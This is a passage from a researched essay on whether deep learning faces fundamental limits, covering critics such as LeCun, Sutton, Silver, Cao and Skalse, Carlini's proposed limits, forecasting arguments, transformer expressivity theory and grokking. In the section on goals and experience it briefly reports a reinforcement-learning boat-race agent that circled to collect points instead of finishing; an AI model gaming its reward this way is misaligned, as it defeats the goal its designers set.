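LeCun's alternative is a world model, a system that takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts the resulting state. A machine could use it to compare plans before acting. In an April 2026 lecture, covered in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost none of the AI agents then in use could predict the outcomes of their actions.

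LeCun's design for such a system is called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A video generator has to predict every pixel, including details that nobody could foresee, such as the exact movement of leaves. JEPA instead compresses what it observes into a more abstract description and makes its predictions at that level. Transformer reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2, a version built at Meta, responded to commands by moving objects it had not seen before. LeCun founded AMI Labs to develop world models and is now its executive chairman. The company has raised over $1 billion. JEPA is a neural network, so LeCun is still using deep learning, though he is betting against text prediction.

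The main reply is that a model trained only to predict sequences may build a world model because doing so helps it predict. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The network came to represent the board in its internal activity and used this representation to play. In another experiment, transformers learned to predict driving directions in New York City almost perfectly, but their internal map contained nonsensical routes and physically impossible features. Transformer's article describes both experiments, which together suggest that a network can predict well with either an accurate or an inaccurate world model.

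In a debate with LeCun, the physicist Adam Brown compared training to evolution, in which a simple rule applied at enormous scale produced complex abilities. According to The Decoder, Brown saw no sign of saturation and pointed out that models had solved Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. LeCun could accept the Olympiad results, since he already grants that language models are well suited to mathematics.

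ARC-AGI-3 bears more directly on LeCun's April claim about predicting the outcomes of actions. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write code for a maze game with guards, the model built a navigation program, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened. The resulting program is a world model in LeCun's sense, although the game's world was small and deterministic.

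The claim about text alone is hard to test because leading models also train on images and other material. It would be wrong if a system trained only on text could learn to drive a car after a few hours of practice. LeCun also makes a wider prediction that the next breakthrough will not come from language models. That would be wrong if a language model trained on many kinds of data learned physical tasks about as quickly as people do.

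### Goals and experience

Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, and his former doctoral student David Silver object that a system trained on human text has no goal in the world and does not learn from its own experience. Text prediction rewards a model for matching what somebody wrote. If the writer was wrong about how to repair an engine, the best prediction is the wrong instruction, and training never tests it on an engine. Developers freeze the weights after training, so the model's later interactions don't change them.

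Silver led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning from 2013 to 2026. His best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a 2017 program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional chess programs. According to Transformer, Silver raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for his company Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to produce superintelligence from experience and play, without imitating human data.

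Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards already addresses part of the objection, because the model learns from its own attempts to succeed. But most of what the model knows still comes from pretraining on human material, and this kind of training needs tasks with clear answers, whereas people can learn even when it is unclear what would count as success.

Silver's approach has the same difficulty. A chess program can check exactly whether it has won, but for most real tasks someone has to define success. In an early OpenAI experiment, a reinforcement learning agent that earned points for hitting targets in a boat race drove in circles collecting points and did not finish. Learning from experience can also be slow. Waymo's self-driving cars improve with experience, but they have driven more than 200 million miles, while a learner in Florida needs 50 supervised hours before taking the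 driving test.

A model with frozen weights can still learn by writing things down, so freezing the weights is less of a barrier than it seems. In Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 system, whose weights were not trained on the test games, each agent learned the rules by experimenting and recording what it found. GPT-6 Astra did something similar in fewer actions than most people needed. But those games are short. After a year in a job, a person usually knows much more about it than a new colleague does, and it is unclear whether notes can replace that kind of learning.

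If a model with frozen weights and good notes kept improving at an ordinary job for as long as a person does, frozen weights would clearly not be a ceiling. If it stopped improving after a few weeks while people kept learning, Sutton and Silver would have a strong case. Even then, a neural network that keeps training while it works could solve the problem. Their argument is about how developers use deep learning, and Silver's own company is pursuing a different use of it.

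### A net with holes

Yuan Cao, who used to work at DeepMind, doubts that even the most advanced language models can invent anything truly new. He told Transformer that they are like "a very, very dense net". More data and more weights make the mesh finer, but small holes will always remain. Cao thinks the human mind works by continually revising a graph of concepts, which is how people could arrive at ideas such as number and entropy. A trained model can recombine what it has stored, but its weights and architecture stay fixed. Cao's company, Unreasonable Labs, therefore combines language models with symbolic methods.

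Recombination is a weaker limit than it sounds. Every computer program combines a few basic instructions, and a mathematical proof combines existing axioms and rules of inference. If a model can combine its ideas in long enough chains, it may reach results that nobody has recorded. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which Levent Alpöge produced working with Claude. If results like that count as recombination, recombination is enough for some of the hardest work people do.

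Fixed weights also do not stop a model from adding a concept, because it can define a term in its notes and use it in later steps, as GPT-6 Astra did with its notation. Cao could reply that the model had seen many notations during training and was only adapting them, but one could say the same of almost any invention, including human ones.

In his company's own example, an engineer asked its system to design a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the system suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model. It produced a similar design that looked passable to them, though neither is an expert. Scientists had been publishing on such structures for decades, so both systems may have drawn on existing work.

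The clearest evidence against Cao would be a useful concept that a language model produced without symbolic help and that researchers could not trace to its training data. Finding one requires a way to recognise new ideas without searching everything ever written. ARC Prize is trying to build such a test. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will contain tasks that require new ideas.

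## The view that only the experiment can tell

Other researchers think neither side has an argument strong enough to settle the matter in advance. On this view, nobody will know how far deep learning can go until developers build and test larger systems.

### The lookup table

In *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* (2023), Joar Skalse examines a common argument that continued scaling should eventually produce human-level AI. On this argument, a system that predicted text perfectly could answer any question as well as a person, because questions and answers are also text. Language models predict text better as they grow, and they seem on course to predict it well enough to reach human level.

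Skalse points out that the same argument works for a lookup table, a program that stores every passage in its training data together with the words that followed it. When the program sees a stored passage, it sets each word's probability to the fraction of times that word came next in the data. For any other passage, it guesses at random. Given enough data and storage, this program would predict text as well as anything could, so it has no ceiling either.

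The table would need an absurd amount of data. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^20, or 10^80, possible passages of 20 words, which is about the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are gibberish, so a fairer count includes only passages that somebody might write. Gwern gives a figure of 0.7 bits per character for human prediction. At that rate, a 20-word passage of about 110 characters carries about 77 bits, so there are about 2^77, or 10^23, plausible passages. A collection of 100 trillion words contains at most 10^14 of them, so the table would have a row for about one in a billion plausible passages.

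Networks can learn general rules such as addition, so this does not make language models lookup tables. But a method with no upper limit can still be useless, so saying that scaling will eventually reach the required capability proves very little. The case for scaling also requires that models get to that level with a practical amount of data and compute. In 2023, Skalse thought it unclear whether they would, and described himself as very uncertain about when AGI would arrive.

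What counts as practical also changes as costs fall. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's best run of ARC-AGI-3 in the standard set-up cost about $26,000, according to ARC Prize. By December, Frieder had reached a higher score on the competition's public leaderboard with an open-source model running on a single graphics card for nine hours. The results come from different leaderboards, but they suggest that the cost of a capability can fall quickly.

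### Ladders, towers and balloons

Steady progress doesn't prove that a method will reach its goal. Skalse imagines a scientist who wants to climb to the moon on a ladder. The ladder's height grows in proportion to the material used, so the scientist concludes that enough material will get it to the moon. Skalse also gives an example from machine learning. Decision trees, which classify things through a series of simple questions, can correctly label 45% of the pictures in a standard test called CIFAR-10, but Skalse says there is no way to get them to 99%.

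Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who was about to join Anthropic, discussed a similar comparison in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025). A taller tower gets people closer to the moon, and a hot-air balloon gets them higher still, but neither can take them there. Carlini used to think that language models were like this. He now sees a problem with the comparison, because physical laws explain why towers and balloons fail. A balloon, for example, rises only while it weighs less than the air it displaces, and the air runs out long before the moon. Nobody knows of a similar law for language models. Critics instead propose limits that they think models will not exceed.

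Around 2021, Carlini himself was confident that training on next-token prediction could not produce answers that stayed coherent for more than a few paragraphs. Models soon produced such answers easily.

### Four proposed limits

Carlini lists four limits that a sceptic might propose. By his account, models had already partly broken three of them by March 2025.

Language models can learn some new tasks from very little experience, despite the claim that they cannot learn from a few examples and so could never pick up a new board game from its rules. Carlini noted that OpenAI's o3 had solved ARC-AGI puzzles from fewer than four examples each, though at great expense. ARC-AGI-3 is harder in this respect because it doesn't provide rules. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) reports that the best verified score was 0.51% when the test came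 out in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra, in its provider's set-up, used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. Models still need far more data than a person to acquire their general knowledge. Carlini accepts this but does not consider it a barrier to further progress.

Carlini cites research in which language models trained on the games of weak chess players played better than any of them, which counts against another proposed limit, that a model cannot be better than its training data. A commenter on Skalse's essay suggested how this can happen. Suppose that in every position, 60% of players find the best move and the rest make different mistakes. A model that always plays the most common move will then always play the best one, even if no single player does. Copying the most common move does not correct mistakes that most players share, but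 reinforcement learning can, because it rewards moves that win whether or not people play them.

The third is that a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it cannot reason more than a certain number of steps ahead. Chains of thought get around this limit. In 2025, models could still process only a few hundred thousand tokens at once, which Carlini compared to the finite memory of an ordinary computer, a limit that rarely matters in practice. Notes saved in files, like those of Frieder's agents, remain available when the earlier text no longer fits.

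Carlini considered producing new knowledge the most plausible barrier, but also the hardest to define, because most new ideas apply old ones to different problems. Mathematical results from 2026 make it hard to defend the claim that deep learning cannot produce new knowledge. *The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes an OpenAI model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the difficulty of approximation. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the problem for years. The proof checker Lean has certified the proof, although Moshkovitz found much of it unclear on first reading.

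### Committing to a line

Carlini asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to write down the least impressive specific result that would change their mind, because otherwise they could dismiss almost anything short of a miracle. He also offered to write a paper with anyone who could propose tasks that people find trivial but no model would solve in the near future. He gave the models a 70% chance of solving them.

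Committing to a line is meant to stop people from moving it afterwards. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson complains of a "neverending shell game" in which, after each achievement, people say that nobody ever doubted AI could do it, and that they will reconsider when it does something harder.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want supporters of scaling to make a similar commitment by predicting, before anyone trains the larger model, exactly which abilities it will have.

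Demis Hassabis has proposed an unusually clear threshold, which he calls the Einstein Test. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Success would be hard to attribute to memorization, because the theory could not have been in the training data. Failure would be harder to interpret, because much less text existed in 1911 than today, and the system might fail for lack of data even if the method had no limit on the capability it could reach.

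When a model exceeds a proposed limit, this shows only that that particular limit was wrong, and there could be another one further on. But if several limits proposed for the same reason have turned out to be wrong, that reason is less trustworthy the next time someone uses it.

### The burden of proof

Carlini accepts that the burden of proof is on people who say they can build a machine that does everything better than humans. Developers could run out of data, compute or money. Reinforcement learning might be a trick that works only once, or each new trick might be harder to find than the last. But he says scaling trends had already held across six orders of magnitude, a millionfold increase, so perhaps anyone who doubts they will hold for another three should explain why they would stop.

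He still expected something fundamental to prevent language models from improving exponentially, but he had "no earthly idea" what it would be. His only argument was that when people scale a technology enormously, they usually run into problems they did not foresee. That is a reasonable general expectation, but it doesn't help predict whether the problem will appear at the next doubling or after another thousandfold increase. Engineers may also solve it. For example, nobody could have packed a million vacuum tubes into a square inch, but engineers replaced them with transistors.

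Progress can also stop for reasons that aren't technical. Carlini gives the example of NASA, whose share of the US federal budget rose from 0.1% in 1958 to about 4% seven years later. The share then halved within five years, and after 1972 nobody walked on the moon for more than half a century, though someone watching in the 1960s might have expected a base there. If investors lost interest in AI, progress might level off well below any technical limit.

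Critics of extrapolation raised a related objection in 2024. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data or compute, describe how well it predicts the next word, whereas people care about what it can do. Larger models had gained new abilities, but no known regularity guaranteed that the next increase in scale would bring more. The critics also pointed to aircraft speeds, which levelled off in the 1970s, and processor clock speeds, which levelled off in the 2000s. In both cases manufacturers decided that going faster was not worth the cost, and nobody could have seen this from the earlier trend.

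Some of these critics went further and concluded that scaling alone had almost no chance of producing AGI. The lack of a guarantee does not justify that much confidence, because a trend can continue even if nothing guarantees that it will. They also relied partly on language models' poor performance on unfamiliar tasks, which has since improved enormously.

### Even odds on a missing idea

Hassabis's uncertainty is more specific. In Y Combinator's April 2026 interview *Demis Hassabis*, he said he was pretty sure that large-scale pretraining, reinforcement learning from human feedback and chain of thought would be part of the final design for AGI, and he could not imagine them being a dead end. But he considered several problems unsolved, including continual learning, long-term reasoning, memory and consistency. For example, a model that can take in a million tokens at once can hold only about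 20 minutes of live video if it records everything.

He gives even odds that existing techniques can overcome these problems with incremental innovation, or that an idea is still missing. He said Google DeepMind was both improving those techniques and looking for new ideas. In January, he had told Big Technology there was still plenty of room to improve known techniques.

The 50% is an expert's judgement, not a calculated figure. It doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that deep learning has a ceiling, since the missing idea could be a new way of training neural networks. In April, Hassabis expected AGI around 2030. By October, according to Kanchwala, he expected it within two to three years, but we can't tell from this whether he still thinks an idea is missing.

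### How long a new paradigm might take

Even if scaling needs a new idea, the delay might be short, the blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years earlier, so he expects an equally important advance in about nine years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, so he expects an advance of that importance in sixteen years.

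Alexander also gives a 25% chance that the wait will be no more than three years for the first kind of advance and five for the second. His figures fit a simple formula. If t years have passed since the last advance, and today is a random moment in the gap between advances, the chance that the next one comes within x years is

P = x / (t + x)

With t = 9, the formula gives a 50% chance (9/18) that the wait will end within nine years and a 25% chance (3/12) that it will end within three. It also gives a 25% chance that the wait will be longer than 27 years. With t = 16, there is a 25% chance of more than 48 years. The formula itself provides no upper bound, but Alexander calls Lindy's law a useful one because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly and AI will increasingly help them.

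The rule also depends heavily on which advances count. Alexander's list includes the multilayer perceptron (1967), an early layered network. Someone applying the rule in 1970 would have given even odds of another major advance by 1973, but the next one on the list came in 2010. More importantly, the rule estimates when the next big advance will arrive, and that advance may not be the one required for AGI.

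Alexander expects a new paradigm to catch up quickly once someone finds it. He says that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that AI companies now have the computers. But they may not have the data. The head of one company that builds world models told the publication Transformer that current general-purpose versions were "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". Improving them requires huge numbers of videos of ordinary tasks, and start-ups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras on their foreheads.

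Alexander also predicts that leading companies will not risk pursuing a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. But Transformer reports that OpenAI has already hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures. This makes a short delay more plausible, because the search has begun before scaling has stopped working.

His arithmetic is weak, but he is right to object that AGI could need a new paradigm and still be near. To conclude that it is far away, the sceptics would also have to argue that the paradigm will take a long time to find and develop.

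### What an experiment can settle

Forecasts with wide error bars are not much help for making plans. In March 2025, Carlini thought that within three to five years, language models might outperform human experts at most economically useful mental work, or might improve only in ordinary ways. He considered both extremes less likely than something in between.

He did name some signs to watch for. A plateau would probably bring more models like GPT-4.5, which he considered only slightly better than GPT-4 despite its much higher cost. Rapid growth would require models to help train their successors, for example by producing solutions that the successors learn from. He saw an early case of this in DeepSeek's R1, which learned from its own correct answers.

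Results since March 2025, including the rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, favour growth over a plateau. Anyone who still thinks a plateau is as likely as it seemed then is ignoring the kind of evidence this view relies on.

A model's failures are weaker evidence of what it can do than its successes are. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. Zeng and colleagues then had the same model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. The model scored 95.35%, with no change to its weights. Developers can study the public games while designing such a system, which may have helped, but the original score clearly understated what the model could do.

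A single success refutes a claim that models cannot do something, but a failure may only mean that the model was too small or that people used it badly. To show that models have a limit, researchers would need to see failures persist across many scales and ways of using the models, and to explain why further scaling could not help, as physicists can for the balloon.

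## Whether a network can represent the program

The most direct way to prove that a neural network cannot do a task would be to show that no setting of its weights does it. Mathematicians have found some limits of this kind, but most apply to networks that have a fixed number of layers and must answer immediately.

### Universal approximation

The universal approximation theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer, meaning a single layer of units between input and output. Suppose each input is a fixed-length list of numbers within some fixed range. For any continuous function of those inputs and any error above zero, however small, some network of this kind stays within that error of the function across the whole range. The theorem holds as long as the rule that the units use to turn their total input into an output is continuous and not a polynomial.

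We learn little from the theorem because it puts no limit on the number of units. A lookup table of unlimited size could do the same job. If we divide each input's range into ten parts and store one value for every combination, two inputs need 100 entries and twenty need 10^20. Mathematicians call this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

Ronald DeVore, Ralph Howard and Charles Micchelli proved in 1989 that cleverer methods cannot escape it if they have to work for every smooth function. Let r be the smoothness of the functions, which is roughly how many times we can differentiate them. The number of adjustable values N must then be at least

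N ≥ C ε^(−d/r)

where C does not depend on ε. The bound assumes that the values change continuously as the target function changes. With ε = 0.1 and r = 2, and leaving out C, four inputs give 100 values and twenty inputs give 10 billion. A tiny black-and-white photograph of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, which gives 10^392.

Networks with a few million weights nevertheless recognise objects in much larger photographs. The functions they learn must therefore be far from arbitrary.

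### Circuits and depth

Many useful functions have an efficient program, and networks can represent those without exponential growth. A common type of unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For two bits x and y, such units can imitate the basic logic gates:

NOT x = 1 − x

x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)

x OR y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

A circuit with a thousand gates therefore becomes a network with about a thousand units, plus some that carry values forward to later layers. A program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, has a circuit of polynomial size for each input length. So if a task has an efficient program, a network of polynomial size can do the task too. This does not contradict the 1989 bound, because most functions have no efficient program.

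The network may need many layers, because a program's later steps use the results of earlier ones. A zigzag function shows how much depth can save. Let t(x) rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, and fall back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. Two units can compute it:

t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2)

Applying t to its own output produces two peaks, and each further application doubles the number. After 20 applications, the graph has 2^20 straight pieces. A network with 20 layers of two units each, 40 units in total, can represent it. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU can add only one bend, so the same graph takes more than a million units.

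### What a transformer can do in one pass

These circuit results allow the network to get bigger and deeper as the input gets longer. A transformer handles inputs of many lengths with the same layers, so theorists ask what a fixed number of layers can do as the input grows.

A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates can solve with constant depth and a polynomial number of gates, where each gate can take any number of inputs. A computer can solve these problems in very few sequential steps by doing a huge amount of work in parallel.

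A transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), outlines the proof. Attention computes averages over the tokens, and threshold circuits can compute an average in constant depth. A constant-depth circuit can therefore replace each layer, and since the number of layers is fixed, the whole circuit has constant depth too. The proof lets the precision of the arithmetic grow with the logarithm of the input length, to about 20 bits for a million tokens. If the precision stays constant, the transformer cannot solve every problem in TC0, because constant-depth circuits without threshold gates can then simulate it.

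Very shallow transformers have a stricter limit. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) that no one-layer transformer can tell whether the number of ones in a bit string is odd or even for strings of every length. Flipping any one of the string's n bits changes the correct answer, but flipping a bit can change a one-layer transformer's output for only about √n of them on average, ignoring logarithmic factors. Two layers are enough for the task, and four are enough under more realistic assumptions about attention and position encoding.

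### Five cups

Tracking cups as someone swaps them around is harder. Suppose that five cups, A to E, stand in a row. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then those in positions 3 and 5, then those in positions 4 and 2. The row changes as follows:

ABCDE → CBADE → CBEDA → CDEBA

Cup A ends up in position 5. The order of the swaps matters. If the first two had been reversed, A would have ended up in position 3. But with a light switch, we only need to know whether it was pressed an odd or even number of times.

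A person can follow the cups by remembering the current arrangement, one of 120, and updating it after every swap. This takes n updates in sequence for n swaps, but a transformer's number of layers doesn't grow with n. According to *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024), no transformer that answers at once can solve the problem for all n unless TC0 equals the class NC1. Circuits for NC1 use gates with at most two inputs, and their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. The cups problem is among the hardest in NC1, so a TC0 solution to it would give TC0 solutions to every problem in the class, which most researchers believe is impossible.

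The number of cups matters because constant-depth threshold circuits can handle four. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that any other state-tracking task in the same family can be converted into the cup task with five or more cups. Examples include following a chess game from a list of starting and destination squares, and working out the values of variables after a piece of code has run.

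Merrill and colleagues also trained networks on a close relative of the puzzle that uses 60 of the 120 arrangements. A recurrent network, which updates an internal state after each item, needed only one layer for every sequence length they tried. Transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew. Two state-space models, a newer design that also passes information along the sequence, needed more layers too. The researchers proved that these models have the same TC0 limit as transformers. But transformers also needed more layers on a similar task that TC0 circuits can solve, so their failures may come partly from training.

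### Writing down the steps

A chain of thought makes tracking the cups easy. The model writes down the arrangement after each swap, so it only has to apply one swap to the last arrangement it wrote. The work per step stays the same however many swaps there are. Without written steps, the transformers tested in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) mostly got about 20% right on a version with five objects, the same as random guessing.

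*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on the number of steps it writes before answering. The table includes later refinements.

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
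| Proportional to n | Any task that needs a fixed number of states, including the cups |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

To prove the result for polynomially many steps, they showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote on its tape and the direction it moved. To find the symbol the machine will read next, the transformer adds up the recorded moves to get the machine's position on the tape, then uses attention to look up the symbol the machine wrote when it was last there. Conversely, an ordinary computer can run each pass of the transformer in polynomial time, so polynomially many passes can solve only problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

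*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* similarly shows that T written steps are enough for a transformer to simulate any circuit with T gates.

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses a simplified form of attention and slightly changes how values are rescaled between layers. The general result does not depend on the simplified attention. A more recent proof, which Kolaitis and Sengupta cite from a 2026 conference, shows that transformers with the usual attention can also imitate any Turing machine if there is no limit on how much they can write.

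The amount of computation required is a bigger problem. A polynomial number of steps could mean n² or n^10, and every written token takes another pass through the model. Merrill and Sabharwal think that polynomially many passes through a large transformer are likely to be intractable in practice.

Models can also do more sequential computation without writing anything, by running the same layers repeatedly before each output. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that such looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. When the number of rounds grows only with log n, they can probably do more.

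### Limits at practical lengths

A model that cannot track cups through every possible number of swaps may still solve every puzzle it is ever given, because it doesn't have to apply the swaps one at a time. Any two neighbouring swaps combine into a single rearrangement, whatever order the cups were in beforehand. The model can therefore combine 1,024 swaps into 512 rearrangements, those into 256, and so on, reaching the final result after ten rounds.

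Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed that a transformer can carry out each round with four layers. For a sequence of n items, it needs at most

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 32 layers can therefore handle at least 64 swaps, and one with 80 layers at least 262,144. (The paper's own figures of 107 and 440,000 ignore the rounding.) Since the formula describes one particular construction, a better one might do more with the same layers.

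They then trained transformers of different sizes on sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements, and recorded how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95% accurate. The best models fitted the formula

layers = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

so about five extra layers doubled the length they could handle. Making the network wider helped far less. With six layers, doubling the width added only about seven items. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of more than a hundred trillion to track 300 items, which a network of ordinary width could do with about 24 layers. This is unusually good agreement between what networks can represent and what training finds, but for a single artificial task.

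Input length can be a tighter limit than depth. The same paper covers graph connectivity, the task of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of links. In theory, 80 layers are enough for graphs with 2.1 billion points. But for a graph of n points, the construction adds n³ blank tokens to the input as working space, so even 128 points require about 2.1 million blank tokens. That is more than many models can take in at once, so the 2.1 billion figure has no practical meaning.

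### Which limits rest on conjectures

Researchers have proved, without relying on unproven conjectures, that transformers that answer at once stay within TC0, and that polynomially many written steps let them solve exactly the polynomial-time problems. The limit on tracking cups depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. For graph connectivity, *Let Me Think!* (2025) relies on a similar conjecture about what computers can do with very little memory. Merrill and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had proved any polynomial-time problem to be outside TC0. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 contains all polynomial-time problems as an open question.

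The claim that written steps add power therefore also depends on a conjecture, except for transformers with constant precision. For those, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves it unconditionally.

The best-known AI proofs of autumn 2026 leave these conjectures open, though some are in the same field. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about circuits that add and multiply numbers. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes it as the algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The result has no direct implications for threshold gates that work on bits. OpenAI's October results included a proof that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, but that proof does not separate TC0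 from NC1 either.

The belief that TC0 differs from NC1 is well founded but could be wrong, as the exponential time hypothesis was. If it is wrong, the main argument that transformers need written steps to track the cups would fail. The exponential time hypothesis implies that no algorithm can solve certain logic puzzles much faster than by trying every combination, and researchers had derived many limits on algorithms from it since 1999. In October 2026, OpenAI proved it false by finding a faster algorithm, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that this had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP had raised it to 96%.

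### Which ceilings remain

Fodor's argument fails as a claim about what networks can represent. If a program with variables and rules for combining them runs efficiently, some network can carry it out. The same is true of LeCun's world models and Cao's revisable graphs of concepts, if an efficient program for them exists. These critics can still argue that training a network to predict text will not teach it such a program.

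The limit on immediate answers probably holds. If TC0 and NC1 differ, any model that has to name the final position of a cup without writing or looping will fail on some long enough sequence of moves, however much data it was trained on. Adding layers only moves the failure to longer sequences. But the limit applies only to immediate answers, and the scaling paradigm already includes letting models write out intermediate steps before they answer.

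If P ≠ NP, transformers cannot solve some problems even with a long chain of thought. For example, no transformer could reliably find the largest group of mutual friends in any given social network in a polynomial number of steps. Neither could any other ordinary computer, nor could people if brains are computers of the same kind. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) still described the P versus NP question as open in December.

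The proofs about chain of thought assume that the text can grow as long as necessary, but real models can process only a limited amount of text at once and have to keep the rest in files.

None of these proofs provides a way to find the right weights. Merrill and Sabharwal designed their imitation of a Turing machine by hand, whereas gradient descent has to find the weights starting from random values.

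## Whether gradient descent can find the program

Even when some setting of a network's weights would do a task, training may never find it. Researchers have shown that gradient descent can learn real algorithms, but they have also proved that it cannot feasibly learn some simple rules.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and much later learns the rule behind them. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022, and in 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside a small transformer as it learns to add modulo 113.

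There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. The network trains on about 30% of them, or roughly 3,800, and the researchers keep the rest for testing. It soon gets every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs is no better than chance, which is less than 1%. Further training seems to achieve nothing for a long time. Then, within a few thousand steps, accuracy on the unseen pairs rises to nearly 100%.

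The training data include sums such as 32 + 41 = 73, but nothing about how to work them out. The network finds a version of the clock algorithm described earlier, with 32 at about 102 degrees on the circle and 41 at about 131. The angles add up to about 233 degrees, the position of 73. As before, the score for each candidate answer is a cosine that peaks at the correct one. The number of times the numbers wrap around the circle, k, determines how well the score separates neighbouring answers. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and the wrong answer 74 scores 0.998. With k = 40, the score for 74 falls to −0.61. The network adds the scores for several values of k, and only the correct answer gets the full score for all of them.

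Nanda and colleagues read this algorithm from the weights and confirmed it by removing parts of the network and measuring the effect. They also found that the circles formed gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs was still poor, so the test score did not show the network's progress, as in the parity experiments by Barak and colleagues. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped when the network lost its memorised answers.

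The network kept changing after it had learned all the training pairs because the researchers used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The general algorithm can fit the training pairs with smaller weights than memorisation can, so weight decay favours it. This explains grokking in this case, but may not explain why networks generalise in other settings.

### Random labels and simplicity

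In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed how much neural networks can memorise. They trained a standard image-recognition network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and it classified new photographs well. They then replaced the labels with random ones and trained the same network in the same way. It learned nearly all the random labels, which did not help it classify new photographs.

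A random choice among ten labels carries about 3.3 bits, so memorising random labels for 50,000 training photographs takes about 166,000 bits. A network with a million weights can easily store that much. When trained on the real labels, the network could have memorised them too, but it learned something that also worked on new photographs. Classical theories used the range of functions a model could fit to predict how well it would generalise. That range was the same whether the labels were random or real, so it cannot explain why the network generalised only when trained on the real ones.

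A common explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to settle on simple solutions among those that fit the data. A fairly simple rule can capture the regularities in real photographs, but random labels have none, so the network has to memorise them.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues (2025) measured this bias for functions that take seven bits and return yes or no. There are 2^128 such functions. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit needed to describe them, so a function picked at random from those that fit the data would almost certainly be complicated. But networks with random weights compute simple functions far more often than complicated ones, and the researchers found this bias strong enough to cancel that growth. They accurately predicted what SGD would learn by combining the bias with how well each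 kind of function fit the data. This supports Lucius's argument that simple solutions take up more of weight space, at least for functions this small.

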